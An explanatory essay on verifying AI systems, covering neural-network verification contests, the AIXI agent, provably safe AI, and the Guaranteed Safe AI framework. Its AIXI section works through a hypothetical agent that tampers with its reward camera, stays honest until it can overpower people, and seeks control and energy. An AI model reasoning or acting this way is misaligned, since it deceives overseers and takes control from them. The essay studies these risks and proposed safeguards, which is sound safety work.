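Bak and Tran proved safety only for a version of the system that rounds its inputs, and only for limited speeds. One proof covers the aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. Another covers a single pair of speeds, 200 feet per second for the aircraft and 185 for the intruder. Using the original networks, they found a near collision when the aircraft was flying at 964 feet per second.

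The networks were an early prototype, so this is not evidence about aircraft in service. It also doesn't refute any of the 130 proofs, because none of the ten properties required the aircraft not to collide. It does show that formal search is useful for finding faults. Bak and Tran also ran random simulations in batches of 1.5 million. On average, 17 encounters per batch ended in a near collision when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude. When they started at different altitudes, the average was only 0.07, so most of those batches would have made the system look perfectly safe.

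### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Verifiers are now much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest in which tools answer the same questions on hardware of equal cost. The contest checks the first four ACAS Xu properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 questions. With a limit of 116 seconds per question, three tools settled all of them, including the five on which Reluplex had timed out. The property holds in 139 cases and fails in 47. Bak and a colleague built one of the three tools, Vibecheck, in two months by having Anthropic's Claude write the code, and it came second overall.

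The field is also growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams, and a year later there were eleven.

The tools are not fully reliable. Eight of the 13 that competed in 2026 gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, although the winner did so only once. Rounding also remains a problem. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that violated a property only within a small numerical tolerance, so two tools could give opposite answers and both count as correct. The 2026 rules no longer let such borderline cases overturn another tool's proof. The organisers eventually want every tool to support its positive results with a proof that a separate program could check.

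Some of the questions now concern whole control systems. In one set, researchers combined a controller with a model of the object it controls, so that a verifier can check whether the system respects its safety limits and stays within a safe set of states. The original ACAS Xu list had no properties of this kind. Three tools answered all 12 questions in the set, but the networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 weights and the systems have only two to six variables.

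The largest network in the contest is an image classifier with 138 million weights. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion, more than 1,000 times as many. Size alone understates how far verification is from handling language models, because a network's design also affects how hard it is to verify. The contest's two vision transformers, which are closer in design to language models, have only 68,000 to 76,000 weights because the researchers who supplied them shrank them to make verification easier.

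Most of the image questions concern robustness around a single picture, so a proof for one picture does not cover the next. Making a network easier to verify can also make it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe classifiers trained with verification in mind. One of the best classifies 57% of a standard set of small pictures correctly. For 35% of the pictures, a verifier can prove that the answer stays correct when each pixel changes by up to 8/255 of its range. Ordinary classifiers get more than 95% of the same pictures right, but without such a guarantee. This supports CSER's worry that systems people can check might be much less capable than other systems.

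### Why a language model is harder

For a language model, the natural region to check would be every text up to some length. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of texts grows exponentially with length, and that a verifier which only runs the model and observes its outputs must try all of them in the worst case. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments, there are 10¹⁰⁰ texts of just 20 words or fragments. Reluplex handled infinitely many inputs by using the structure of the network, so a huge number of inputs doesn't by itself rule out a proof. But no tool in the contest comes close to doing the same for a model of frontier size.

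It is also unclear what to prove. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that formal methods require a precise definition of correctness. A rule such as "never output 'clear of conflict' when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching" is precise without fully defining good flying, so the notes go too far when they add that if people had a precise definition, "we probably would not need a neural network anymore". Still, one of the ACAS Xu researchers' ten properties was wrong even though they had a table of correct answers to work from, and nobody has such a table for honest conversation.

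The contest includes a set of 1,080 questions about language. Some concern sentences in which a user asks whether a chatbot is human. A separate language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with about 4,000 weights sorts the lists into two classes. The verifier checks that the network assigns the same class to every list within a box of values around the lists for the sentence and its paraphrases. But the proof covers only the small network. The language model could convert a new paraphrase into numbers outside the box. Even if the network recognises the question, the chatbot could answer that it is human.

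## AIXI: an agent defined by one equation

Anyone can read every weight in an ACAS Xu network, but they can tell little from the weights about what the network will do. AIXI, by contrast, is a theoretical agent whose entire behaviour follows from one formula, so it is about as mathematically transparent as an AI can be. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed the theory behind it in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (2000). He combined decision theory, which covers how to act when the probabilities are known, with Ray Solomonoff's theory of how to predict when they are not.

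### The formula

AIXI interacts with the world in steps. At each step it takes an action *a*, then receives an observation *o*, such as a camera image, and a reward *r*, which is a number. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the rule for choosing the action at step *k*:

```
a_k := arg max     Σ     ...  max     Σ     [r_k + ... + r_m]   Σ  2^(-ℓ(q))
           a_k  o_k r_k       a_m  o_m r_m                      q
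```

It is easiest to read from the right.

- ***q*** is a program for a fixed general-purpose computer, *U*. Each program is a hypothesis about the world: it takes AIXI's actions as input and outputs the observations and rewards that would follow. The last sum includes only programs that reproduce AIXI's history so far and then produce the particular future under consideration.
- **2^(-ℓ(*q*))** is the program's weight, where ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simpler hypotheses count for more.
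- ***r_k* + ... + *r_m*** is the total reward from the present step to step *m*, the last one AIXI takes into account. This limit is its horizon.
- **The alternating Σ and max** work through the future one step at a time, rather as a chess program works through moves and replies. Each Σ averages over what the world might do, and each max assumes that AIXI then takes its best action. The "arg max" at the front selects the action with the highest expected total.

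Suppose one step remains and only two programs fit the history. The first is 10 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for turning left and 0 for turning right. The second is 12 bits long and gives the reverse. The first has four times the weight, so the expected reward is 0.8 for left and 0.2 for right, and AIXI turns left.

Once someone has chosen the possible actions and inputs, the computer *U* and the horizon, the formula determines everything AIXI will do, except how it chooses between equally good actions.

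### Two hypotheses about reward

The formula adds up the numbers that arrive as reward and has no term for what people meant to reward. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably take control of the reward signal.

Michael Cohen explains the argument in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Imagine a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number from 0 to 1. A camera films the display, software reads the number, and the agent receives it as its reward. This setup assumes away the problem of measuring what people care about, but the agent still has two hypotheses that fit everything it has observed:

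- The reward is the number on the box. This is what people intended.
- The reward is the number the camera sees.

The two numbers have always matched, so past data can't separate the hypotheses. But the agent can hold a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.8. The reward will then be 1, which refutes the first hypothesis. No experiment could refute every hypothesis of the second kind, because the agent can only get reward through its input.

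One of the interviewers suggests covering the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replies that if people press a button to cancel a reward, the agent can adopt the hypothesis that reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. He leaves open whether enough such complications would make the agent disregard these hypotheses.

### When a test is worth its cost

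Suppose AIXI has 1,000 steps left and honest work earns a reward of 0.8 per step. It assigns 10% probability to the hypothesis that reward is whatever number reaches its input, and 90% to the intended one. If each hypothesis is a single program, these probabilities mean the first program is about three bits longer than the second. Testing the hypotheses takes one step and forfeits that step's reward.

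Without a test, AIXI expects a total reward of 1,000 × 0.8 = 800. Testing takes one step and loses that step's reward of 0.8. If the 10% hypothesis is right, AIXI can then raise its reward from 0.8 to 1 on each of the other 999 steps, a gain of 199.8. If the hypothesis is wrong, AIXI returns to honest work. The expected gain is 0.1 × 199.8, or about 20, which is more than the 0.8 lost. So AIXI runs the test and expects a total of about 819.

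The test is worth running at any probability above about 0.4%, so the result would hold even well below 10%. But it depends on the horizon, since at 10% the test is worth running only if more than 41 steps remain.

This calculation leaves out how people would react. Suppose the test succeeds, and people will switch AIXI off immediately if they catch it tampering. Honest work would earn 799.2 over the remaining steps and successful tampering would earn 999, so tampering is the better choice only if AIXI has more than an 80% chance of getting away with it. Cohen likewise says that an agent unable to take over would do badly by tampering visibly. Such an agent would keep working honestly, and its good record would be poor evidence of what it would do once it could overpower people.

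An agent that could overpower people would have good reason to do so. Control would be an instrumental goal in Omohundro's sense, and the agent would always have reason to seek more. University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* quotes Cohen as saying that the agent can always use more energy to protect its sensors, even against a remote chance of a comet strike. AIXI's formula doesn't penalize energy use, so any reduction in that chance would justify using more, including energy that people need to grow food.

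### Six assumptions

Cohen says the argument moves uncertainty about the future into its assumptions. AIXI's formula guarantees that some of these assumptions hold, but others depend on where someone puts the agent.

| Assumption | In AIXI's case |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do | Built in: AIXI considers every program that fits its history |
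| It plans rationally under uncertainty and takes account of the value of information | Built in: the formula maximises expected reward |
| It has no overwhelming initial bias towards the intended hypothesis | Depends on the task and on *U* |
| Experiments are cheap | Depends on the task and the horizon |
| Its possible actions are rich enough to make a takeover possible | Depends on what people connect it to |
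| A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat weaker opponents if winning is possible | Plausible, if its hypotheses describe the world well enough |

The third assumption fails for an agent that only plays chess. "Reward comes from winning" is a simple hypothesis, but the alternative has to describe a planet, a computer and an alterable record of the result. If that took 100 extra bits, AIXI would give the alternative a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰, far too low to justify testing it.

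The choice of *U* matters because it determines which programs are short. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) points out that AIXI may stop exploring too early if its initial weights make it expect to lose too much reward by exploring. With an unlucky *U*, AIXI might never cover the camera, but it might also never learn to do its job well.

Hutter had expected otherwise in 2012, when he guessed that AIXI would probably not hack its reward system. He compared such hacking to taking drugs and reasoned that an early death would reduce the agent's long-term reward. He did list manipulating or threatening its teacher as a way for AIXI to get more reward. In its summary, the University of Oxford compares the agent to a heroin addict but notes that tampering, unlike heroin, would not impair its judgement. The formula was the same in 2012 and 2022, so knowing exactly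 what an agent computes doesn't make the consequences obvious.

### Does any of this apply to real systems?

Nobody can run AIXI, because the halting problem makes its sum over programs impossible to compute exactly. Hutter describes AIXI as only "limit-computable", meaning a computer could produce guesses that eventually settle on the right action, but nobody could be sure when they had settled. His 2000 paper also gives a version restricted to programs of at most *l* bits and *t* units of running time, but this needs on the order of *t* × 2^*l* computation, or about 10³⁰ × *t* when *l* is only 100. A cruder approximation learned to play Pac-Man, tic-tac-toe and a simple form of poker without being given the rules.

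Ebtekar and Cohen still consider AIXI a suitable model of advanced agents, partly because large neural networks, like AIXI, favour simple explanations. This is a reason to expect the two to learn in somewhat similar ways, but it is much weaker evidence that they pursue the same goals.

AIXI also fails to treat itself as part of the world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "Cartesian dualist", because it assumes that nothing in its environment can overwrite its way of choosing actions. A real agent runs on a computer that someone can reprogram or unplug. AIXI could predict that its rewards would stop if that happened, but not that the formula would no longer choose its actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI is too complex to appear in any of its own hypotheses, so it cannot correctly model a world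 that contains another AIXI. In such a world, theorems that assume the true world is among its hypotheses no longer apply.

These gaps make it harder to predict how a physical AIXI would respond to a shutdown threat. They weaken the argument about the camera less, because the camera and the piece of paper are both outside the agent, so AIXI can learn how they affect its reward.

The most serious objection for present-day AI is that a trained system need not maximise reward, a point the interviewers on Hear This Idea attribute to Alex Turner, among others. Training uses reward to select some versions of a system over others, much as a breeder might choose whichever of ten puppies does best at some task. The chosen puppy need not care about the breeder's verdict or even know about it.

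Cohen's reply is about agents that have to discover their goal as they go. Suppose an agent plays a series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing, and it could then tamper with that observation. This is a good reply for agents that learn new tasks after training, but it doesn't show that such an agent would keep following the score once a higher score no longer meant doing the task better. AIXI would, because its formula adds up only rewards, but nobody has a comparable formula for what a trained network pursues.

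### A boxed and short-sighted agent

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) agrees that AIXI would eventually seek power to control its reward, and proposes a modified agent that would have no use for power over the outside world. The agent, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), runs on a disconnected computer with a verified operating system, in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types back observations and rewards. In some episodes, which become rarer over time, a human mentor chooses BoMAI's actions so that it can learn from them.

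BoMAI maximises only the reward for the current episode. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and all its remaining steps get a reward of 0. So the rewards for that episode are fixed before the operator can affect anything outside.

A loophole remains, because BoMAI might adopt the hypothesis that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, not the number the operator typed. It could then try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that would later alter the memory. To discourage such hypotheses, Cohen and colleagues penalise every hypothesis for the memory it needs to predict events within an episode. A hypothesis in which outside events affect the reward has to model the outside world as well as the room, so it should need more memory. Each extra memory cell multiplies a hypothesis's weight by a number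 β between 0 and 1. If β is a half, 100 extra cells reduce the weight by a factor of about 10³⁰.

They prove that as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless hypotheses approaches 1. Harmless here means that nothing BoMAI causes outside the room during an episode can affect that episode's reward. The proof goes as follows:

1. BoMAI's leading hypothesis eventually becomes very accurate.
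2. With a severe enough penalty, it very probably ends up using no more memory than a perfectly accurate description of the world.
3. By assumption, every harmful hypothesis that is accurate enough uses more memory than that.
4. So BoMAI eventually stops using harmful hypotheses.

The first step requires the true world to be among BoMAI's hypotheses, so the agent would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives. Cohen and colleagues therefore call it "wildly intractable". The third step has only modest empirical support. Among AI agents that scored above the median on a public leaderboard, those in larger environments used more memory, but that is little evidence about hypotheses involving tampered memory cells. The design also depends on a room that leaks no information and a computer that nobody has tampered with.

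The theorem also gives no date by which BoMAI becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to learn that an open door means no more reward long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans, but their argument for this is informal. BoMAI's answers can still be wrong even if it lacks ambition, because it earns reward for whatever convinces the operator. Cohen and colleagues don't regard this as dangerous, since people can discover a mistake and try again. That is reasonable when the answer is a mathematical argument, but less so when it is a drug that patients take before anyone finds the mistake.

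Ebtekar and Cohen drop the box and make the agent pessimistic instead. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its hypotheses allow rewards as low as a large negative number. Suppose the agent in the earlier example sees a 0.1% chance that covering the camera would bring a reward of −1,000 on each of the remaining 999 steps. That adds an expected loss of about 1,000, compared with an expected gain of 20, so it leaves the camera alone. If its expected reward falls too low, it hands control to a trusted mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own reward-maximising rule won't cause any event that a sufficiently simple test can detect unless a mentor has caused it first. The guarantee therefore depends on what the mentors do, and it doesn't cover harms that take a long description to identify.

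Researchers could predict the danger and design both repairs because they knew exactly what AIXI maximises, but being fully specified does not make AIXI itself safer.

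## Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal for machines that demand proofs

AIXI is transparent because Hutter wrote its formula, but engineers get their most capable systems by training neural networks that nobody can read. In their 2023 paper, Tegmark and Omohundro propose that engineers stop deploying such networks. Networks would still learn tasks, but AI would then rewrite what they learned as ordinary code with a proof attached, and computers would run only code that has such a proof.

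### Is proof the only path?

Tegmark and Omohundro call this "the only path to controllable AGI" in their paper's subtitle. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at practically any intellectual task. They assume that some AGIs will be hostile, or will work for hostile people. A hostile AGI could bribe or blackmail a guard and fake evidence that it is safe, but it couldn't fake a valid proof or break a law of physics. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk he gave soon after the paper, Tegmark says he uses "provable" to mean that the harm would be physically impossible, a much stronger standard than persuading a judge.

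Tegmark and Omohundro base their argument that no other path exists on Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem. Under this theorem, any statement that is true in every situation satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful enough AGI may find it.

This only works if the axioms describe the machine completely. Suppose the axioms for a vault specify that its lock opens only for the right key, but omit the hinges. Then "nobody gets in without the key" can't be proved, even if the real hinges are welded on, because the axioms don't rule out a burglar lifting the door off. A complete description of a computer avoids this problem. The computer has a finite number of states, so any true safety property could in principle be proved by checking them all. But one gigabyte of memory has about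 2^8,000,000,000 states, so the proof might be too long for anyone to find or store.

The weaker claim that only a proof gives a guarantee still holds. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that a system could be safe without anyone checking a proof, but people would then have to rely on evidence that a hostile AGI could fake. This is a good reason to want proofs, but it doesn't show that every other approach will fail.

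### Four steps

The proposal works as follows:

1. Engineers train a neural network to do a task, which is much easier than searching all possible programs for one that works.
2. Another AI studies the trained network and rewrites its algorithm as readable code. Alternatively, a language model writes the code directly.
3. People write a specification, and an AI produces a proof that the code meets it. Code that comes with such a proof is called proof-carrying code.
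4. Before running the code, the hardware checks the proof. If the proof is missing or invalid, the hardware refuses.

Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the code or the proof, because a separate program checks the proof. One such checker, for the formal language Metamath, is about 300 lines of Python. The network itself is never deployed, so nobody has to prove things about its weights the way Katz and colleagues did for ACAS Xu. If the second step goes wrong, the code may work badly, but the proof still applies to it.

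Tegmark and Omohundro want the same kind of check on physical devices such as drones and laboratory equipment. Secure hardware would test each action against a formal rule, which they call a provable contract, before allowing it. For example, a chip might work only in certain places, or only while a regulator keeps sending it digital tokens. The regulator could then shut the chip down by no longer sending them.

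The first step poses a problem because engineers have to run a network to train it. The network has no proof at that point, so hardware that strictly enforced the rule would not run it. Training would need a separate rule, perhaps one requiring proof that only the extracted code can leave the computer. A verified kernel like seL4 could provide part of that proof.

### What researchers have extracted so far

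*Opening the AI black box*, by Michaud, Liao and colleagues, including Tegmark (2024), tested the second step with a method called MIPS. The team used small recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a few numbers, called the hidden state, from each item to the next.

One network learned to add binary numbers. Its hidden states fell into four tight clusters, which is as many as two bits can represent. The two bits turned out to be the current digit of the answer and the carry. MIPS tabulated how these bits changed at each step and searched for a short formula that fitted the table. The core of the Python program it produced is:

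```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b+c+d>1
```

Here *c* and *d* are the next digits of the two numbers, *b* is the carry and *a* is the digit of the answer. The symbol ^ gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. To add 3 and 1, which are 11 and 01 in binary, the program starts from the right. The digits 1 and 1 give 0 and a carry of 1. Then 1, 0 and the carry give 0 and another carry, which becomes the leading 1. The answer is 100, or 4. The network learned this method, the same one children learn at school, from examples.

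The researchers then translated the program into Dafny by hand and proved it correct. In his talk, Tegmark says the proof covers "any numbers whatsoever", but the theorem covers only numbers with ten binary digits. There are only about a million such pairs, so a laptop could have tested them all. The demonstration is useful mainly for showing that the first three steps can be joined.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that saw examples of each task, solved 30, and it failed 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. Each task was to turn one or two short lists of numbers into another list, for instance by adding up the last five numbers. MIPS could extract a program that finds the remainder when a running total is divided by 3, but it couldn't do the same for division by 4. It generally failed when the hidden states were too noisy or when the network used continuous quantities.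 Michaud and colleagues had discarded every task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so the success rate for the first two steps together would be lower.

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, extended extraction to a transformer, the type of network behind language models. They built a small one whose parts can do little more than copy a number from elsewhere in the list or combine two numbers. The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks. The programs also closely matched the network on five tasks with continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object, which MIPS couldn't handle. They were 99% accurate on binary addition, slightly worse than MIPS.

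Language models can now do some of this work without a special method. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a network that plays the video game Breakout. Each model translated it into Python, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. But Astra had written that network itself, weight by weight, to carry out a plan, and only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero. When the researchers trained networks on three new games in the ordinary way, Astra worked out from the weights where things were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked.

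Some skills may not have a readable program. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, its network got about 50% of them right, while a trained network of the same size got 97%. Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance when code replaces a network, because once a good algorithm exists, other software can run it just as fast. This is plausible for addition, but the algorithm for recognising handwriting may just be thousands of weights, which would be no easier to understand in Python. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, also doubts that explicit software will beat machine learning at what machine learning does best. He adds that a user could turn a verified tool into an agent with a simple loop.

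In a later talk also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark conjectures that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge it can turn into code. He says cats can't code at all, while people can write down a modest fraction of what they know. If he is right, extraction will get easier as AI improves. But the 2023 paper raises the concern that an AI able to explain itself this well might already be an AGI, and some researchers think that would be too late.

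The third step has gone much better. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write both code and proof for 12,504 formal specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, 44% in a version of Rust and 27% in Lean. Claude's proofs for 123 libraries followed a year later. Having a language model write verified code directly now looks more promising than extracting code from a trained network, at least for tasks that people can specify.

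The fourth step hardly exists. Tegmark and Omohundro list provably compliant hardware as an open problem, along with ways to detect every physically possible attack on it. They suggest surrounding a device with sensors and erasing its secret keys if anyone tampers with it. Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, objects that even a valid proof covers only a design, so buyers might have to take a machine apart to confirm that it matches.

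### Two proofs for a DNA synthesiser

Tegmark and Omohundro discuss a scenario in which terrorists use an AGI to design a deadly virus and then hire a laboratory to make its DNA. Under their proposal, the AI that designs molecules would produce only designs that were "provably safe for humans". DNA synthesisers, which build DNA from a written sequence, would not operate "without a proof of safety", a phrase that could mean two very different things.

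It could mean a proof that the machine never makes a sequence on a list. Suppose the list has one entry, GATTACA (real entries would be much longer). An order of 1,000 letters contains 994 stretches of seven letters, and the machine must reject the order if any stretch matches. Programmers could prove that the control software rejects every possible order that contains a match, much as Andrews and Zhang proved facts about CPython.

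Laboratories can already screen DNA orders in a similar way. SecureDNA, launched in late 2022, compares stretches of each order with a database of hazards. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) explains that the system applies a one-way transformation to the order and the database before comparing them, so the comparison reveals the contents of neither. But *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) describes SecureDNA as a service for honest laboratories, and the service doesn't stop a dishonest one from skipping the check. SecureDNA also lets qualified customers order certain dangerous sequences, so a proof would have to cover those permissions too.

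The other possibility is a proof that a new sequence is harmless to people. Checking the sequence against a list can't establish this. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), AI-assisted design can give a known hazardous function a sequence so different that similarity-based screening may not recognise it. The proof would have to be about what the molecule does in a human body.

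Dickson argues that this would require simulating the virus and the body together, possibly for years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes of a minimal cell, which has two billion atoms and is much simpler than a human cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, so simulating one for a year would take roughly 10¹⁸ times as much work, even if its cells were that simple and never interacted. The simulation would also need to start from detailed data about a body. Dickson notes that when Google scientists mapped a millionth of a human brain, the data filled 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would fill 1.4 million petabytes. Hatfield-Dodds says the proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

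Omohundro replies that simulation isn't the only way to prove something about a physical system. His example is a weight on a spring, whose total energy *E* stays constant:

*E* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*²

Here *m* is the mass, *v* its speed, *k* the stiffness of the spring and *x* the distance from the resting point. The first term can't be negative, so *x* can't exceed √(2*E*/*k*). If *E* is 4 and *k* is 2, we know without simulating the motion that the weight will never move more than 2 units from rest. So Dickson is wrong if he means that only a full simulation could give a proof. But the spring has a simple quantity that limits its motion, and Omohundro doesn't name anything comparable that limits the harm a new virus can do.

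Omohundro also says he never claimed that formal methods can supply the rules for any safety property people might want. He expects the first provable contracts to be digital versions of existing rules, such as those for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. A commenter on Dickson's critique similarly says the proposal was only to check narrower questions, and quotes the example of "DNA synthesizers that provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens".

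The commenter took that example from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Tegmark and Omohundro wrote with others. It doesn't appear in the 2023 paper. The later paper isn't limited to lists either. Dickson quotes another passage from it about proving that the risk of harmful applications stays below a set bound.

The 2023 text mostly supports the critics. "Provably safe for humans" is the broader guarantee, and Tegmark and Omohundro also say that proof could ensure an AGI never invents bioweapons, which a list of known pathogens can't do. Hatfield-Dodds gets one detail wrong. He applies the phrase "safe for humans" to the synthesiser, while the paper applies it to the AI that designs the molecule. The "proof of safety" that Tegmark and Omohundro require for the synthesiser could be a check against a list, and they recommend starting with properties that are easy to specify. But the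 terrorists in their scenario have a newly designed virus, and a synthesiser that refused only known pathogens might make it.

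## Guaranteed Safe AI and the UK programme to build it

Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to replace trained networks with code that carries a proof. A year later they joined David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and 11 others in writing *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which describes a broader family of proposals. These allow engineers to keep a network that nobody can read, as long as they check its outputs before those outputs take effect.

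### A gate with three parts

Besides the AI itself, the system has three parts:

- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- **Specification:** here, a statement of which of those effects are acceptable.
- **Verifier:** a component that checks, relative to the world model, whether an output meets the specification, and gives evidence that other people can audit.

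If the verifier can establish that an output meets the specification, the output goes ahead. Otherwise the system blocks it.

The ACAS Xu networks show why the world model matters. Bak and Tran could search for collisions only because they added a model of how the aircraft move.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't give the assurance people will need from very capable AI. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of American bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison slightly overstates how much theory can help with AI, because AI safeguards must also withstand people who deliberately look for weaknesses.

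### A drone beside a wall

Suppose an AI designs a controller for a drone that inspects a tall building. The drone starts 20 metres from the wall.

In the world model, the drone moves one metre each second, either towards the wall or away from it. Gusts vary, but the chance of moving towards the wall is never above 40%. The specification requires the chance of *ever* touching the wall to be below 1 in 1,000.

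The verifier can answer a question about unlimited time, which no number of simulated flights can do, by using a certificate. A certificate is a formula that may be hard to find but is easy to check. Here it is a risk score of (2/3)^*d*, where *d* is the distance to the wall in metres. The score is 1 at the wall and about 0.0003 at 20 metres.

Moving a metre closer multiplies the score by 3/2, and moving a metre away multiplies it by 2/3. In the worst wind the model allows, the average multiplier is:

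0.4 × 3/2 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.6 + 0.4 = 1

So the score never rises on average, however long the drone flies. If the drone touched the wall, the score would reach 1. If the chance of that were above 0.0003, the average score would have to rise above its starting value, which it can't. The drone's chance of ever touching the wall is therefore at most 0.0003, or about 1 in 3,300, so the verifier approves the controller.

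Real systems need much more complicated certificates. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for the UK programme, programme director Nora Ammann suggests training a neural network to act as the certificate when nobody can write one by hand. An AI would do the difficult search, and a small trusted program would check the result.

### Strong and weak versions

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. These are some of their levels:

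| Part | Weak | Stronger | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can read | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification (0 to 7) | 2: a rule in ordinary language, which an unreadable AI interprets | 3: hand-written formal rules for a few limited properties | 7: everything that people might want, in every context |
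| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a sound bound on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

An accurate simulator can still be a poor world model. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) gives the example of a model that has learned to associate poor visibility with collisions. Engineers also need to know how worsening visibility affects a particular vehicle's safety, and under what conditions their answer holds. A learned simulator usually leaves those conditions unstated, but at level 3 someone has written them down, so an expert can dispute them.

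The levels can vary within one system. Engineers might have a very strong model of a sensor and a much weaker one of the people around it. Even a perfect model of physics would leave gaps. For example, whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone.

Ammann, one of the 2024 paper's 17 authors, distinguishes three forms the verifier's guarantee can take in a reply to critics, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The strongest is a plain proof, for instance that two subsystems never run at the same time. The next strongest is a sound bound, such as a chance of at most 1% that a component gets hotter than 15°C. The drone's 1 in 3,300 is a bound of this kind.

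The weakest guarantee holds only in the limit, as the number of simulations grows without bound. Suppose 1 in 10,000 possible wind patterns makes a drone crash. A program that simulates random patterns will eventually find the crashes. After 5,000 runs, though, there is still a 61% chance that it has found none, in which case it would estimate the risk at zero.

Dalrymple and colleagues count all three as quantitative guarantees. They also say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, which can at least calculate how much it has left unchecked. A system could therefore be called "guaranteed safe" with no firm bound on its risk when it is switched on.

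### What an error in the model costs

The proof about the drone assumes that the model is right about the wind. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for cases where the model might be wrong. Let *e* be the largest chance that the model goes wrong at any one step, given that it has been right so far. The chance that it is right for *n* steps is then at least (1 − *e*)^*n*. A controller that always obeys the specification in the model will obey it in reality over those steps with at least that probability.

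Over a million steps, an *e* of one in a million gives only 0.37, while one in a billion gives 0.999. At one step per second, a million steps take less than 12 days, and over a year even an *e* of one in a billion gives only 0.97.

The original formula omits the condition "given that it has been right so far", but needs it to be correct. A model that is certain to fail exactly once in a million steps, at a random step, has a one-in-a-million chance of failing at any particular step. Without the condition, the formula would give it a 0.37 chance of getting through all million steps without an error, but the true chance is zero.

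The value of *e* is also hard to determine. Engineers would need about three billion error-free steps to show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that errors are rarer than one in a billion steps. That would take one drone 95 years. A thousand drones could do it in five weeks, but the result would hold only for the conditions they flew in.

A capable AI makes the estimate even less reliable. If it searches through many plans for one that the verifier will pass, it may find a plan that passes only because the model is wrong. An error rate that engineers measured on ordinary flights could then be far too low.

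### Why "do not harm people" is hard to write down

The drone's specification was easy to write because a wall has a definite position. Specifying that an AI must not harm people is harder because someone has to define both harm and what it means to cause it.

One approach, mentioned in Ammann's 2026 plan, is to limit the probability of a harmful outcome compared with what it would have been if the system had done nothing. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of dying without treatment. A treatment with a 1% death rate rightly passes this test, but so does one with a 9% death rate, even when the better treatment is available. If the rule instead compares each treatment with the best one available, any doctor who chooses a slightly worse treatment counts as harming the patient. Philosophers and lawyers argue about such cases, and a formal specification has to settle them in advance.

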